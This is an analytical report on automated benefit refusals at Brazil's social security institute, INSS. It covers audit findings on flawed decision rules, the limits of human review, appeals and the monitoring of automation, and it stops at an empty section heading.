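It filed these refusals under "existence of an open employment record". The heading also covered people whose CNIS entry showed a job with no end date, which is a weak sign of employment. CGU notes that the register often contains entries for old jobs that nobody closed, so a person who lost a job years ago can still appear to have it.

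Automatic refusals on this ground began in July 2021 and averaged 2,207 a month for the rest of that year. In 2022 there were 120,220, or about 10,000 a month. They made up roughly a quarter of all automatic refusals of the disability benefit.

On 30 December 2022, INSS and two ministries issued a joint ordinance establishing that declaring paid work in the Cadastro Único was not, on its own, a reason to refuse or suspend the benefit. INSS would count the declared earnings towards the family's income per person, which has its own limit. In January 2023, refusals over open employment records fell to 112, of which 28 were automatic.

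The ordinance changed only how INSS treated the declaration, so the size of the fall suggests that nearly all the earlier refusals depended on the declaration and very few on unclosed jobs in the CNIS. However, INSS may have switched off the rest of the scenario at the same time, which would produce the same figures. Someone who had told the government about a little casual income could lose the benefit without anyone working out whether the family was still poor enough to qualify.

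The software correctly applied the law as INSS then interpreted it, but that interpretation was open to dispute. The law provides for suspending a benefit when the recipient works, but is less explicit about someone who earns a little and has not yet received any benefit. An official who doubted the interpretation could have raised the issue after a handful of cases, whereas the scenario applied it to 120,220 claims before the ministries settled the point. The government abandoned the rule but left the people affected to undo its effects, and CGU expected them to apply again, appeal or go to court.

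### Nobody had set the acceptable risk

INSS's risk policy of May 2020 made its Governance Committee, a senior body, responsible for setting the institute's "risk appetite", meaning how much risk it would accept to reach its goals. But CGU found that INSS had no formal statement of that level, and that no governance body took part when technical staff made major changes to automatic decisions. INSS had committees for digital governance, integrity and procurement, but none to advise the Governance Committee on benefits.

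For a refusal scenario, acceptable risk means how many entitled people INSS is willing to turn away in exchange for faster decisions. If a scenario refused 10,000 people a month and 5% of them were entitled to the benefit, INSS would wrongly refuse 500 people every month. Technical staff can estimate the error rate, but whether 500 wrongful refusals are tolerable depends on what the institute owes its claimants. A senior official should have to make that judgment and sign it.

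On 27 December 2022, the committee adopted an action plan for 2023 that made expanding automatic decisions a strategic objective (INSS, 2022). Senior managers had thus endorsed growth in automation and set targets for it, but left others to decide how many mistakes were acceptable.

In October 2022, only two of INSS's 19,510 active staff worked directly on automatic decisions, or twelve including managers and related units. The units in the benefits directorate had asked for thirty more management posts, but the directorate received twelve, which its managers considered too few. According to CGU, INSS tested scenarios before they went live but did not check the quality of the decisions they then produced. The maternity scenario would have passed a test of whether it refused everyone who answered "no", even if some of those refusals were wrong.

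There is a reasonable case for letting technical staff change rules without senior approval. A committee that had to approve 715 scenarios would either delay them all or sign without reading, and a long queue also harms people. CGU accepted that staff need freedom to make timely adjustments, and wanted senior approval only for decisions with a large social impact. It also suggested consulting the federal public defenders and prosecutors, who see refused claimants in court, but acknowledged that this could cause delays. Scenarios that end in a refusal and the deadline tool are obvious candidates for senior approval, because both can end a claim before any official has read it.

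### How INSS replied

CGU recommended that INSS create a formal process for drafting, approving and monitoring scenarios, in which a governance body would set the level of risk, and that it review the existing scenarios that put claimants' rights at risk. In its August 2023 reply, annexed to the audit, INSS called both recommendations pertinent and promised to bring together its technical departments to define the work and draw up a plan. INSS mentioned no role for senior management, whose absence was the problem the auditors had raised.

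INSS's automation unit agreed that it had too few people. It pointed to a structure it had already proposed, which included one division to write down the rules for automatic processing and others to monitor the results.

INSS disputed the finding about deadlines. A normative instruction from the institute's president gives claimants at least 30 days to supply missing documents. If they don't, INSS must either decide the claim on the evidence it has or, if that evidence is insufficient, close the file once 75 days have passed. The deadline tool refuses claims after 35 days without considering the evidence. INSS argued that this was consistent with the instruction, because 35 days was the 30-day minimum plus five days for the claimant to see the message. It said the 75 days applied only to special cases, such as a representative who had not proved the right to act for the claimant. It asked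 CGU to drop the recommendation.

When the auditors met INSS again in September 2023, the institute confirmed that the tool neither examined the merits of a claim nor waited 75 days. CGU therefore kept its recommendation but softened it, asking INSS to reconsider whether its rules were consistent. INSS's arithmetic adequately explains the 35 days, but not why software may skip evidence that the instruction requires officials to use. Automatic refusals of the disability benefit for missing documents also rose sharply, from an average of 342 a month between January and July 2022 to 9,019 a month between August and December.

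### Scenarios that nobody had written down

More than two years after INSS accepted the recommendation on scenarios, its own auditors asked to see the rules. The department in charge replied that it had no consolidated report describing them all. In October 2025 the auditors found 623 scenarios in the system for the six benefits they were examining, 536 of them active. The system listed only a code and a name for each, so the auditors could not tell which combination of answers and records triggered which action.

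Software decided 543,419 claims for those six benefits in the first half of 2025 and refused 280,231 of them (52%). This is lower than the 2022 share, but the two can't be compared directly because the later audit left out the assistance benefits for disabled and elderly people.

INSS had also automated decisions on a special pension for children severely disabled by congenital Zika syndrome, although its ordinance on automation did not mention this benefit. Software decided 563 of these claims in six months and refused 541. The form asked families "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?") without explaining that B60 was INSS's internal code for the pension they were applying for. The auditors read 36 of the refused claims and found that the family had answered "no" in 24, the same problem as with the maternity benefit.

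Other scenarios accepted answers that could not be true. In one case, the software refused a survivor's pension where the form listed a one-year-old as legally emancipated. The system had the child's age but did not apply the minimum age for emancipation, and INSS's auditors recommended that it do so. In another case, the form asked a representative claiming for an 11-year-old for "your" relationship to the dead person, and he truthfully gave his own. The software treated him as the claimant and refused the claim. The auditors observed that such claims would be properly analysed only if people gave untrue answers.

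Without a written specification, nobody can compare a scenario with the regulation it is supposed to carry out. INSS's rules for rural workers require an official to review any period of farm work that the databases neither confirm nor rule out. The auditors found nine claims that software had refused without this review. In two of them, the claimant would have had enough years for a pension if the missing periods had been proved.

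Several departments replied to the 2026 audit. The technology directorate said it had not had time for a detailed analysis. The department that sets the rules for recognising claims said it had nothing to add and was waiting for the final version. The department that manages workers' records agreed that the automation rules for rural claims, as the auditors described them, did not comply with INSS's procedures, and added that other departments were responsible for deciding which claims the software should handle. The auditors gave INSS 180 days to carry out all twelve recommendations, including one to map and document every scenario.

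## Human review of individual decisions

Under its maternity rule, INSS could refuse a mother's claim without any official opening her file. Human review, which many governments now require, can correct a wrongful refusal only if the reviewer notices the mistake and has a reason to act on it. Brazil's federal court of accounts (TCU) found that INSS officials wrongly refused claims slightly more often than the software did.

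### Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that requiring "human oversight", meaning human review of individual outputs, makes faulty systems easier to adopt without making them safer.

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. One of these, Brazil's data protection law, lets software decide alone but requires protections for the people affected. Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the software. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the reviewer can override the output, understands how the system works and weighs other information too. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". A right to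 human review afterwards relies on the person already harmed to request it, and they may not know the right exists.

Green then argues that people review software's output poorly even when they have real discretion. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It leads people to miss problems that the software doesn't flag and to follow its advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

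People also override software when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green thinks the problem is partly the task itself, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

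If review works this badly, a rule requiring it mainly gives the agency a defence. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. The reviewer can also be blamed for the system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective.

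There is less evidence that requiring human review lets systems go ahead than that people review badly. Green gives telling examples, but he doesn't compare agencies that had to provide human review with agencies that didn't, so we can't tell how many of these systems would have gone ahead without the requirement. His evidence on reviewers also comes largely from people reviewing predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which are harder to check than whether a form contradicts an employment record.

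### An experiment with biased recommendations

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants for jobs or loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, which stood in for performance at work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used them and favoured men and Germans.

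Each of the 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model, and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers warned people using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as much as the fair ones, but neither had a strong influence. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This small influence was still enough to change who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, but they showed no such preference when using a fair model and discriminated against women when using a generic one. The generic models also biased their choices against Italians.

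Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people often ignored advice that would have earned them money. In the Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence on whether reviewers can spot bias. The researchers paid professionals according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones, at over 91% against 84.5%. Someone who followed biased advice may have noticed the bias but followed the advice anyway to earn more. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An agency that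 rewards its reviewers for something other than catching errors should expect them to follow biased advice too.

### When the reviewer knows more than the software

The professionals in the experiment saw only the facts that the generic models had used, so they had little basis for correcting a model. Reviewers in real agencies often know more. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. These staff screen calls reporting possible abuse or neglect, and what callers told them may have helped.

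An official at INSS would have a similar advantage, because the automation doesn't read claimants' documents. INSS's internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals from the first half of 2025. In 110 of them (42%), the software had refused the claim because of answers that conflicted with the claimant's own attachments or with the CNIS employment register. Some of those claimants will have had no right to the benefit anyway. But even an official who predicts less accurately than a model can see that a woman answered "no" to a question about leaving work when her employment record shows that she left.

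Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm's advice if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. This gives them their own view to compare with the output.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling of an appeal judge in Cartagena who had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's family had to share the cost of treatment, and had copied the answers into the ruling. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had decided the case and worked out the reasons before consulting the chatbot. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning, and told the body that administers the courts to write guidelines.

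Green criticises similar reasoning by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change one.

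This objection is weaker in the Colombian case, because a judge might use a chatbot only to help with the wording. The harder problem there is proving that the judge decided before reading the chatbot's answers, since only the judge knows this unless the court keeps a dated draft.

### Officials and software at INSS

According to the news agency Folhapress, TCU auditors found that 13.2% of refusals by INSS officials in 2023 were wrong, compared with 10.94% of automatic refusals between January and May 2024. TCU considered both rates above the acceptable maximum. Another 28.64% of the automatic refusals had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal.

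The samples come from different periods and the software gets the easier claims, so the comparison does not show that the software was better. TCU expected automation to make difficult cases a growing share of officials' work. An official with a higher error rate on hard cases may still judge any given claim better than the software would.

The inconsistent cases could also reverse the ranking, because the software's error rate is only 2.26 percentage points below the officials'. If about one in thirteen of the software's inconsistent refusals was wrong, the two rates would be equal. Folhapress gives no matching figure for inconsistencies in officials' refusals. It also gives no sample sizes, so the gap could be due to chance.

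The two percentages are also shares of refusals, not of all decisions, and in 2022 the software refused a larger share of claims than officials did (65.6% against 50.9%, according to CGU). Applying TCU's error rates to those shares gives about 7.2 wrong refusals per 100 automatic decisions and 6.7 per 100 decisions by officials. These results are only illustrative, because the CGU and TCU figures cover different years and benefits. At the software's 52% refusal rate for the six benefits audited in early 2025, its figure would fall to about 5.7.

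TCU left out several kinds of benefit, including the assistance benefits for disabled and elderly people. Its error rates therefore do not cover the disability claims that INSS refused because applicants had declared some paid work.

Automatic grants can be wrong too. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) summarises a TCU ruling from June 2026, which found that the software disregards records with unresolved problems when it grants a benefit. Some people may therefore get less than they are owed, and a count of wrong refusals would not include them.

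INSS responded to the refusal figures by pointing to Supertec, its programme for re-examining finished claims, whose supervisors had upheld the final decision in 91.8% of nearly 30,000 cases. That figure combines grants and refusals. An earlier TCU audit separates them for random reviews created in 2021, which covered decisions made when officials still handled most claims. Supervisors rejected 279 of 3,563 decisions (7.8%), close to the rate implied by INSS's figure. The rejected decisions included 253 of the 1,979 refusals (12.8%) but only 26 of the 1,584 grants (1.6%). An overall success rate of 92% is therefore compatible with about one refusal in eight being wrong.

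### Why officials refuse wrongly

TCU compared officials deciding alone with software deciding alone, so its results don't measure how well officials would check the software's decisions. But the comparison helps explain why INSS's officials make mistakes, and the pressures behind those mistakes would also apply to a reviewer.

INSS measures its staff by the number of claims they finish. Aroldo Cedraz, the TCU minister in charge of the case, said this may lead an official to choose "the apparently faster solution, which is refusal" (Imenes 2025, in the newspaper Correio da Manhã). Officials earn no extra points for giving proper reasons for a refusal or communicating with the claimant, though both make a case more complex. INSS told the news outlet Agência Pública that full-time teleworkers, about 40% of the staff, have output targets 30% higher (INSS 2026).

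In TCU's survey, 73% of staff agreed that their workload made it harder to keep up with changes in the law, and 40% said they usually worked beyond their set hours to meet their targets. Only 19% said the workload harmed the quality of their analysis, though people may be reluctant to say that about their own work. Officials struggled to get technical answers from INSS, so they asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group.

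If INSS told these officials to review automatic refusals under the same targets, they would earn points fastest by confirming the refusals, which would give them a reason to confirm even without automation bias. TCU ordered INSS to match its productivity targets and points to the complexity of the work.

### How well supervisors caught errors

Supertec is the closest thing INSS has to a test of human review, although its supervisors mostly check the work of other officials rather than of software. The earlier TCU audit covered January 2021 to March 2022. The auditors randomly sampled 120 reviews of retirement and survivors' pensions and redid each one from the beginning.

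They disagreed with the supervisor in 68.3% of cases. Most of these disagreements were over errors that didn't change the outcome but that the supervisor should have sent back for correction. In 7.5% of cases, the supervisor was wrong about whether INSS should have granted or refused the benefit, though given the margin of error, the true figure could be from 2.9% to 12.1%.

Even the 7.5% figure is worse than it looks, because most of the original decisions were right, and a supervisor could get those right by approving everything. TCU doesn't report how many of the supervisors' mistakes were approvals of wrong decisions. If all of them were, about 15% of the original decisions were wrong (the 7.8% that supervisors rejected plus the 7.5% they missed), and supervisors caught only about half of them.

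None of the 11 supervisors TCU interviewed had received training specific to the task. The electronic questionnaire let supervisors finish a review with questions left blank, which happened in 58.3% of the sample. Supervisors could also reach different conclusions about the same kind of fault. These results are therefore better evidence of how untrained reviewers perform without a common standard than of how well human review can work.

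About 57% of the staff at Brazil's social security agency (INSS) who completed a claim in 2021 had none of their work reviewed. The others had fewer than two cases reviewed on average, or 0.2% of the claims they completed. Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) found that INSS had not made quality control a priority because it would slow progress in reducing the queue of claims.

### What it would cost to read every refusal

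Reading all 280,231 automatic refusals for six benefits in the first half of 2025 would take officials about 46,700 hours, at ten minutes each. About 50 full-time staff could do this in six months, assuming each worked about 930 hours. That is fewer than three in every thousand of INSS's active staff, who numbered 18,785 according to Imenes.

Ten minutes may be enough to compare a claimant's answers with the attachments and the CNIS, but is too short to reconstruct a farm worker's career. A cheaper option would be to send officials only the refusals in which the answers conflict with the file. The table assumes that these make up 42% of refusals, as in the internal auditors' sample, and that INSS can identify them.

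| Refusals reviewed | Minutes each | Hours over six months | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 280,231 | 10 | 46,700 | 50 |
| All 280,231 | 30 | 140,100 | 150 |
| Only those with conflicting answers (about 118,100) | 10 | 19,700 | 21 |
| Only those with conflicting answers (about 118,100) | 30 | 59,000 | 63 |

These figures may be optimistic, judging by Supertec's record. An average of 35 supervisors completed 469 reviews a month, or about 13 each. At that pace, INSS would need nearly 3,500 people, almost a fifth of its staff, to keep up with the automatic refusals. Quick checks would surely need fewer people, since Supertec's supervisors had a long questionnaire to fill in and may have had other duties. Still, the estimate is a reason to time a few hundred reviews before setting a budget.

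The time spent on each error caught is a better guide to whether review is worthwhile. Suppose 10.94% of automatic refusals are wrong, as TCU found for 2024, and reviewers catch half of these. At ten minutes per file, INSS would spend about three hours of an official's time for each wrongful refusal caught. That seems a small amount of time to keep someone from losing a pension or maternity pay, and INSS would save some of the time it now spends on repeat claims and lawsuits.

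INSS can find labour on this scale to reduce the queue. It told Agência Pública that one programme alone had analysed 388,900 requests by mid-March 2026. If INSS also paid for reviews by the number completed, reviewers would probably confirm a great many refusals.

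## Notice, correction and appeal

Officials who are paid per file have little reason to look for mistakes in a refusal, whereas the claimant has a strong reason to and often knows the facts better than anyone at INSS. But INSS's handling of automatic claims went wrong at every stage of a challenge, from telling claimants about the decision to making a new one.

### Refusals without usable reasons

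INSS's procedural rules require each decision to state which legal requirements the claimant did and did not meet. Staff must also attach the extracts from INSS's systems that they used in the analysis. In a sample of 261 automatic refusals from the first half of 2025, INSS's internal auditors found only 20 files with all the required extracts. Of the other files, 72 had nothing from the benefit systems and 169 had only a summary of contribution time or the decision letter.

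INSS's own ordinance on automation permits this gap by letting the software close a refused claim without attaching the benefit-system extracts. INSS states in the same ordinance that automatic analysis uses the same criteria as an official and produces the same result, so it is hard to see why the claimant should get less information. Some people needed a court order to make INSS add the contribution times and earnings it had used.

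The letters could also mislead claimants about what to correct. In some survivors' pension cases, INSS wrote that "the documents presented do not prove the stable union", although the automation does not read documents. A widow who received that letter would probably look for better documents, when the problem may have been a wrong answer on the form.

Some people who applied for an old-age pension before reaching the minimum age received a standard letter about the requirements of a 2019 constitutional amendment. The letter did not say that they were too young. INSS refused others for "receipt of another benefit" when they were receiving none, although its own calculation showed that they met the requirements. It had previously suspended or ended a benefit of theirs over fraud or irregularities. INSS may have had good grounds to examine these claims closely, but its rules assign that to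 an official. Because the stated reason did not mention the earlier fraud or irregularities, the claimants couldn't respond to them. None of the 36 Zika pension files the auditors read gave a reason for the refusal.

INSS has started adding to some files a fuller document that sets out the claimant's answers, her contributions and the conditions for the benefit. The auditors considered this an improvement. But the document doesn't explain how to prove a period of work that INSS left out, and every copy in the sample had fields for the date when payments would start, even though INSS had refused the claim.

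In two maternity cases from April 2025, the auditors found a decision but no claim on file, so they could not tell who had applied, through which channel or with what documents. According to Imenes, TCU had given INSS until September 2025 to prevent decisions that had no record in its task management system. The internal auditors checked the contents of the files but not whether claimants had opened their letters, so their findings don't show how many people never learned of a refusal.

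### Correcting an answer

Claimants' own forms contained many of the errors. Of the 261 refusals, 110 rested on answers that conflicted with the claimant's attachments or with the CNIS. These conflicts were most common where the software relied on the answers without checking them against government records. They affected 46 of the 60 refused claims for survivors' pensions and 35 of the 56 for the benefit paid to prisoners' families, but only 29 of the 145 for the other three benefits.

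Several claimants answered that they had no documents to prove a partnership or financial dependence, then uploaded documents in the field for such evidence. The software could detect that the field contained files, so INSS could have used the contradiction to trigger a question to the claimant or send the file to an official. Instead, the software relied on the claimants' answers and refused the claims.

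On the pension form, some applicants answered that they had worked on a farm, in public service or in the armed forces, and attached proof. But they did not add those years to the list of jobs on another screen, and INSS had not told them that they needed to. The software counts only the years on the list, so an applicant could believe she had proved ten years of farm work when none of them would count.

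INSS told Rest of World that users can correct mistakes from earlier claims in the app. That helps people who can use the app and know which entry is wrong. Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker in northeast Brazil, is illiterate, and her daughter had to file her claims. In February 2025 the system refused her a pension because it had recorded her as a man. Brazil lets rural women retire at 55 and rural men at 60, so this error alone would have been enough for a refusal.

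De Brito got her pension in March only because she knew someone at the national confederation of agricultural workers. Her case went directly to INSS's directors, who found and corrected the mistake. The app had at first been a relief to her because the nearest INSS office was four hours away by bus. She had spent years claiming sick pay through it, and many of her claims were refused over small errors.

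Journalists look for striking cases, so hers doesn't show how common such errors are. But many other claimants would have similar trouble with a written form. Nearly 15% of people in rural Brazil were illiterate in 2022, three times the urban rate. Some farm workers' claims are also hard to fit into a form, for example when several families work land that one person owns. INSS refused around 34,300 claims by rural workers in January 2025, down from 53,400 a year earlier, though this could be because fewer people applied.

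### Applying again instead of appealing

Claimants can appeal to the Social Security Appeals Board (CRPS), but Rest of World reports that they have to do so through the same app and wait an average of 278 days for a response. Many people file a new claim instead.

In the auditors' sample, 78 of the 261 refused claimants (30%) applied again. Within the same six months, 24 of these made at least two further claims, and one person filed ten requests. Fifteen people eventually had the refusal reversed through a new claim, which an official decided in every case.

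Applying again was a sensible response to a refusal that gave no proper reasons, especially for anyone who could not wait nine months for an appeal. INSS's spokesperson complained to Rest of World that some people misuse the app by filing repeatedly in the hope of a different result, but nearly one in five of those who tried again got one. Some of them may have qualified only later, for instance by reaching the minimum age, and others who reapplied may still have been waiting for a decision when the auditors checked.

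Filing a new claim is a poor substitute for an appeal. If payments run from the date of the new claim, the claimant loses the months in between. INSS has to process the same dispute twice, and nothing forces it to examine why the first decision was wrong. People who apply again also don't show up in the appeal figures.

### Why appeals understate error

CGU reported the total number of appeals for the five benefits in its audit and the number against automatic refusals. The difference is the number against officials' refusals.

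| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusals | 204,275 | 869,558 |
| Appeals against automatic refusals | 10,915 | 50,464 |
| Share appealed | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Officials' refusals | 1,929,521 | 2,076,402 |
| Appeals against officials' refusals | 135,113 | 149,545 |
| Share appealed | 7.0% | 7.2% |

CGU extracted these figures in February 2023, when some people who were refused in late 2022 may not yet have appealed. This can't explain the whole difference, because the gap was slightly larger for 2021 refusals, which people had already had at least a year to appeal.

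The lower appeal rate doesn't by itself show that the software makes fewer mistakes than officials. People may instead appeal less because they don't understand the refusal, because applying again is faster, or because they know their claim was hopeless.

It also can't be used to estimate the number of errors. Suppose INSS's software refuses 100,000 claims and 10.94% of the refusals are wrong, the rate TCU found for 2024. That makes 10,940 wrongful refusals. At the 2022 rate, people would appeal 5,800 of the 100,000. Even if every one of those appeals came from someone wrongly refused, 5,140 wrongful refusals, or 47%, would go unappealed. If people were equally likely to appeal whether or not the refusal was correct, only about 635 of the 10,940 would lead to an appeal. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. (The error rate and the appeal rate come from different years and sets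 of benefits, so this is only an illustration.)

Changes in appeals over time are more useful than their level. After INSS began refusing maternity pay based on one unclear question about leaving work, appeals on that ground rose from 259 against refusals made in 2021 to 5,181 against those made in 2022. The share of these refusals appealed rose from 3.7% to 8.6%. Anyone tracking appeals by ground of refusal would have had reason to look at the question. But more than 47,000 of the automatic refusals on this ground led to no appeal, so relying on appeals to correct individual decisions would have left most of them unreviewed.

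### Pensions granted for less than is due

People are even less likely to contest a decision in their favour, but an automatic grant can also cost a claimant money. INSS's software counts doubtful periods of work when it checks whether to refuse a retirement pension, but not when it grants one. According to CGU, automatic grants also leave out contribution time that the claimant reported but that is missing from the CNIS.

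Each rule makes sense by itself. INSS shouldn't refuse someone who might qualify, and it shouldn't pay for years that nobody has proved. But when the software grants a pension without the disputed years, INSS doesn't first ask the claimant to prove them, so she may not realise they were left out.

The internal auditors compared the pensions that the simulator had shown to 60 successful applicants with the pensions INSS granted them. The largest gap was between a simulated pension of R$5,776.39 a month and a granted pension of R$2,538.93. In other cases, the CNIS had flagged periods because of a labour court case, a mismatch in the employer's data or late registration. Claimants could have resolved such problems with documents, and some might then have received more.

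The audit report gives inconsistent figures for how often pensions differed from the simulated amounts. Its summary and conclusion give 50 of 60 (83.33%). The main text gives 49 of 60 but prints the percentage as 71.66% instead of 81.67%. A footnote lists 29 pensions below the simulation, 20 above it, 10 equal to it and one with no simulation. The correct count therefore appears to be 49, and the 50 probably includes the case with no simulation.

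The 29 lower pensions matter most, and in 11 of them the gap was more than R$500 a month. This doesn't prove that INSS underpaid all 29 people, because the simulation includes periods that might prove invalid when examined. The auditors also found 1,294 requests to revise automatically granted retirement pensions, and 89% of those applicants said the amount was wrong. That percentage is weak evidence about pensioners in general, since people who think their pension is correct rarely ask INSS to revise it.

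In decision 1498/2026 of 10 June 2026, TCU ordered INSS to change its systems and procedures so that claimants receive the undisputed amount and a formal notice of any pending problem whose resolution could raise that amount. Grupo JML reports that TCU thought the existing arrangement put speed ahead of giving people the best benefit they were due. INSS has up to 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026 if the period runs from the date of the session.

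In January, INSS's own auditors had proposed instead that INSS block an automatic grant until the claimant had been able to supply documents or ask for the analysis to continue. TCU's approach is better for most people with a disputed period, because they get some money while they look for proof. But it may not suit someone who has to choose between two ways of calculating the pension. One unemployed claimant saw a simulated pension of R$7,501.11, but INSS then moved the start date back to a time when only a less generous rule applied. The claimant received R$6,506.38, with no explanation of the rule or of the option to withdraw the claim. A person in that position needs notice before INSS grants the pension.

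### The right to review under Article 20

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law gives people the right to request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. INSS's automatic refusals appear to fit this description. The article does not specify whether a person has to carry out the review.

The version that Congress passed in 2018 required that review be done "by a natural person". President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional measure in December of that year. In 2019 Congress added a paragraph that again required human review, and left the data protection authority to adjust the duty to the size and nature of the organisation. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and affect credit analysis.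 Congress let the veto stand.

Those who think automated review is enough can point out that lawmakers twice considered requiring human review, yet the law does not require it. Others argue that the right to review has no value unless the review can change the decision. They also rely on the law's broader principles, such as transparency and non-discrimination.

INSS's fixed rules are a good test of the second argument. If the software applies the same rule to the same answers, it will refuse the claim again. An automated review could help only if something had changed, such as a corrected answer, an updated CNIS record or a repaired rule. Such changes are possible, so the argument doesn't establish that every review needs a person. But the claimant first has to know what to correct, and officials made every reversal in the auditors' sample.

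The dispute probably matters more for a bank's customers than for INSS's claimants, who can already take a refusal to the appeals board. Claimants may find another part of Article 20 more useful, which entitles people to ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, subject to trade secrets. INSS would struggle to answer such a request fully because it has no consolidated description of the scenarios its software uses.

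### When appeals become easy to write

The effort of writing an appeal limits how many people file one, and chatbots now remove much of that effort. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in requests that strained a public service and that AI use may have caused. They found 84 potential cases in 11 of the countries. The requests included court claims, benefit applications, freedom of information requests and comments on planning proposals. In 87% of the cases, the suspected cause was that language models made it easy to produce legally sophisticated text.

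Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants there now more often challenge refusals when money is at stake, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that they are more likely to win.

The study can't establish how much of any surge AI caused. It included a case only if a government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI, and government officials had done so in 58 of the 84 cases. But officials can be wrong, only 25 cases had figures on volume over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT came out. The search also missed surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

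Brazil was the only Latin American country in the search. In its INSS case, people tried to get sickness benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, which is fraud rather than a surge of appeals. INSS's exposure to mass appeals can therefore only be inferred, but the service has two features that Schmitz and colleagues associate with high risk: a successful claim is worth money, and difficult procedures have so far held demand down.

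If chatbots raised the share of automatic refusals that people appeal from 5.8% to 20%, the board would receive about 123,000 more appeals at 2022 volumes for the five benefits in CGU's audit, an increase of 62%. Waiting times would presumably grow well beyond 278 days unless the board got more staff. But if about one automatic refusal in nine is wrong, thousands of the extra appeals would come from people who should have received the benefit. The chatbot would be compensating for a letter that didn't explain the decision to them.

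Standard forms may limit the extra reading that AI-written appeals create for officials. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before generative AI. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase. INSS could use a short form that states the reason for the refusal and shows the data behind it. The form would need space for claimants to explain what is wrong in their own words, because yes-or-no questions caused many of the original errors.

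Governments can also respond by making appeals harder to file. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done this in 14 of the 84 cases, using fees, access limits or similar obstacles. These measures are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people and those with few digital skills the most. The researchers prefer that governments prepare, including by setting up digital identity checks that would let an agency limit how many requests each person makes. At INSS, a strict limit would stop someone from filing ten requests in six months, but it could also block people like the 15 in the auditors' sample who got their benefit only by applying again.

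## Monitoring by the agency that runs the system

INSS tracked the share of claims that software decided, but not how many people applied again after an automatic refusal, so its internal auditors had to estimate that number from a sample of files. It also had no estimate of how many of the more than half a million automatic decisions covered by the audit were right.

### The 55% target

INSS aimed to have software decide 55% of benefit claims by December 2025, up from an earlier goal of 50% by the end of 2023. It measures progress by dividing the total number of automatic decisions in its two benefit systems by the number of benefits claimed. It calls the result TRDA, from the Portuguese for "total claims decided automatically". The auditors found no other indicator of how the automation was performing.

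Grants and refusals raise TRDA equally, whether or not the decision is correct. INSS doesn't break the figure down by benefit, so a manager could not have learned from it that software was refusing nearly every Zika pension claim. The figure also leaves out everything before the final decision, including the automatic requests for documents.

Repeat claims can even raise the indicator. Suppose software decides 50 of 100 claims, then 12 of the people it refused file again and software refuses them again. If INSS counts each filing as a new claim, software has decided 62 of 112 claims, or 55.4%, and INSS would have met its target without deciding a case for any additional person. The real effect is probably smaller, since officials decide some repeat claims.

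TRDA doesn't show whether automation is shortening the queue either, though an agency with a long queue has good reason to track how much work its software takes on. According to INSS's *Relatório de Avaliação do Plano Anual de Ação 2025* (2026), the average age of pending claims rose from 77 days in January 2025 to 96 in December, against a target of 58. INSS attributes this partly to demand, which grew by about 23% in the first ten months. Some of that growth may have come from people reapplying after a refusal, but INSS had no way to tell how much. Reapplications probably don't explain most of it, because the new demand was concentrated in incapacity and assistance benefits, many of which need a medical examination.

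### The feedback form and the reopening rule

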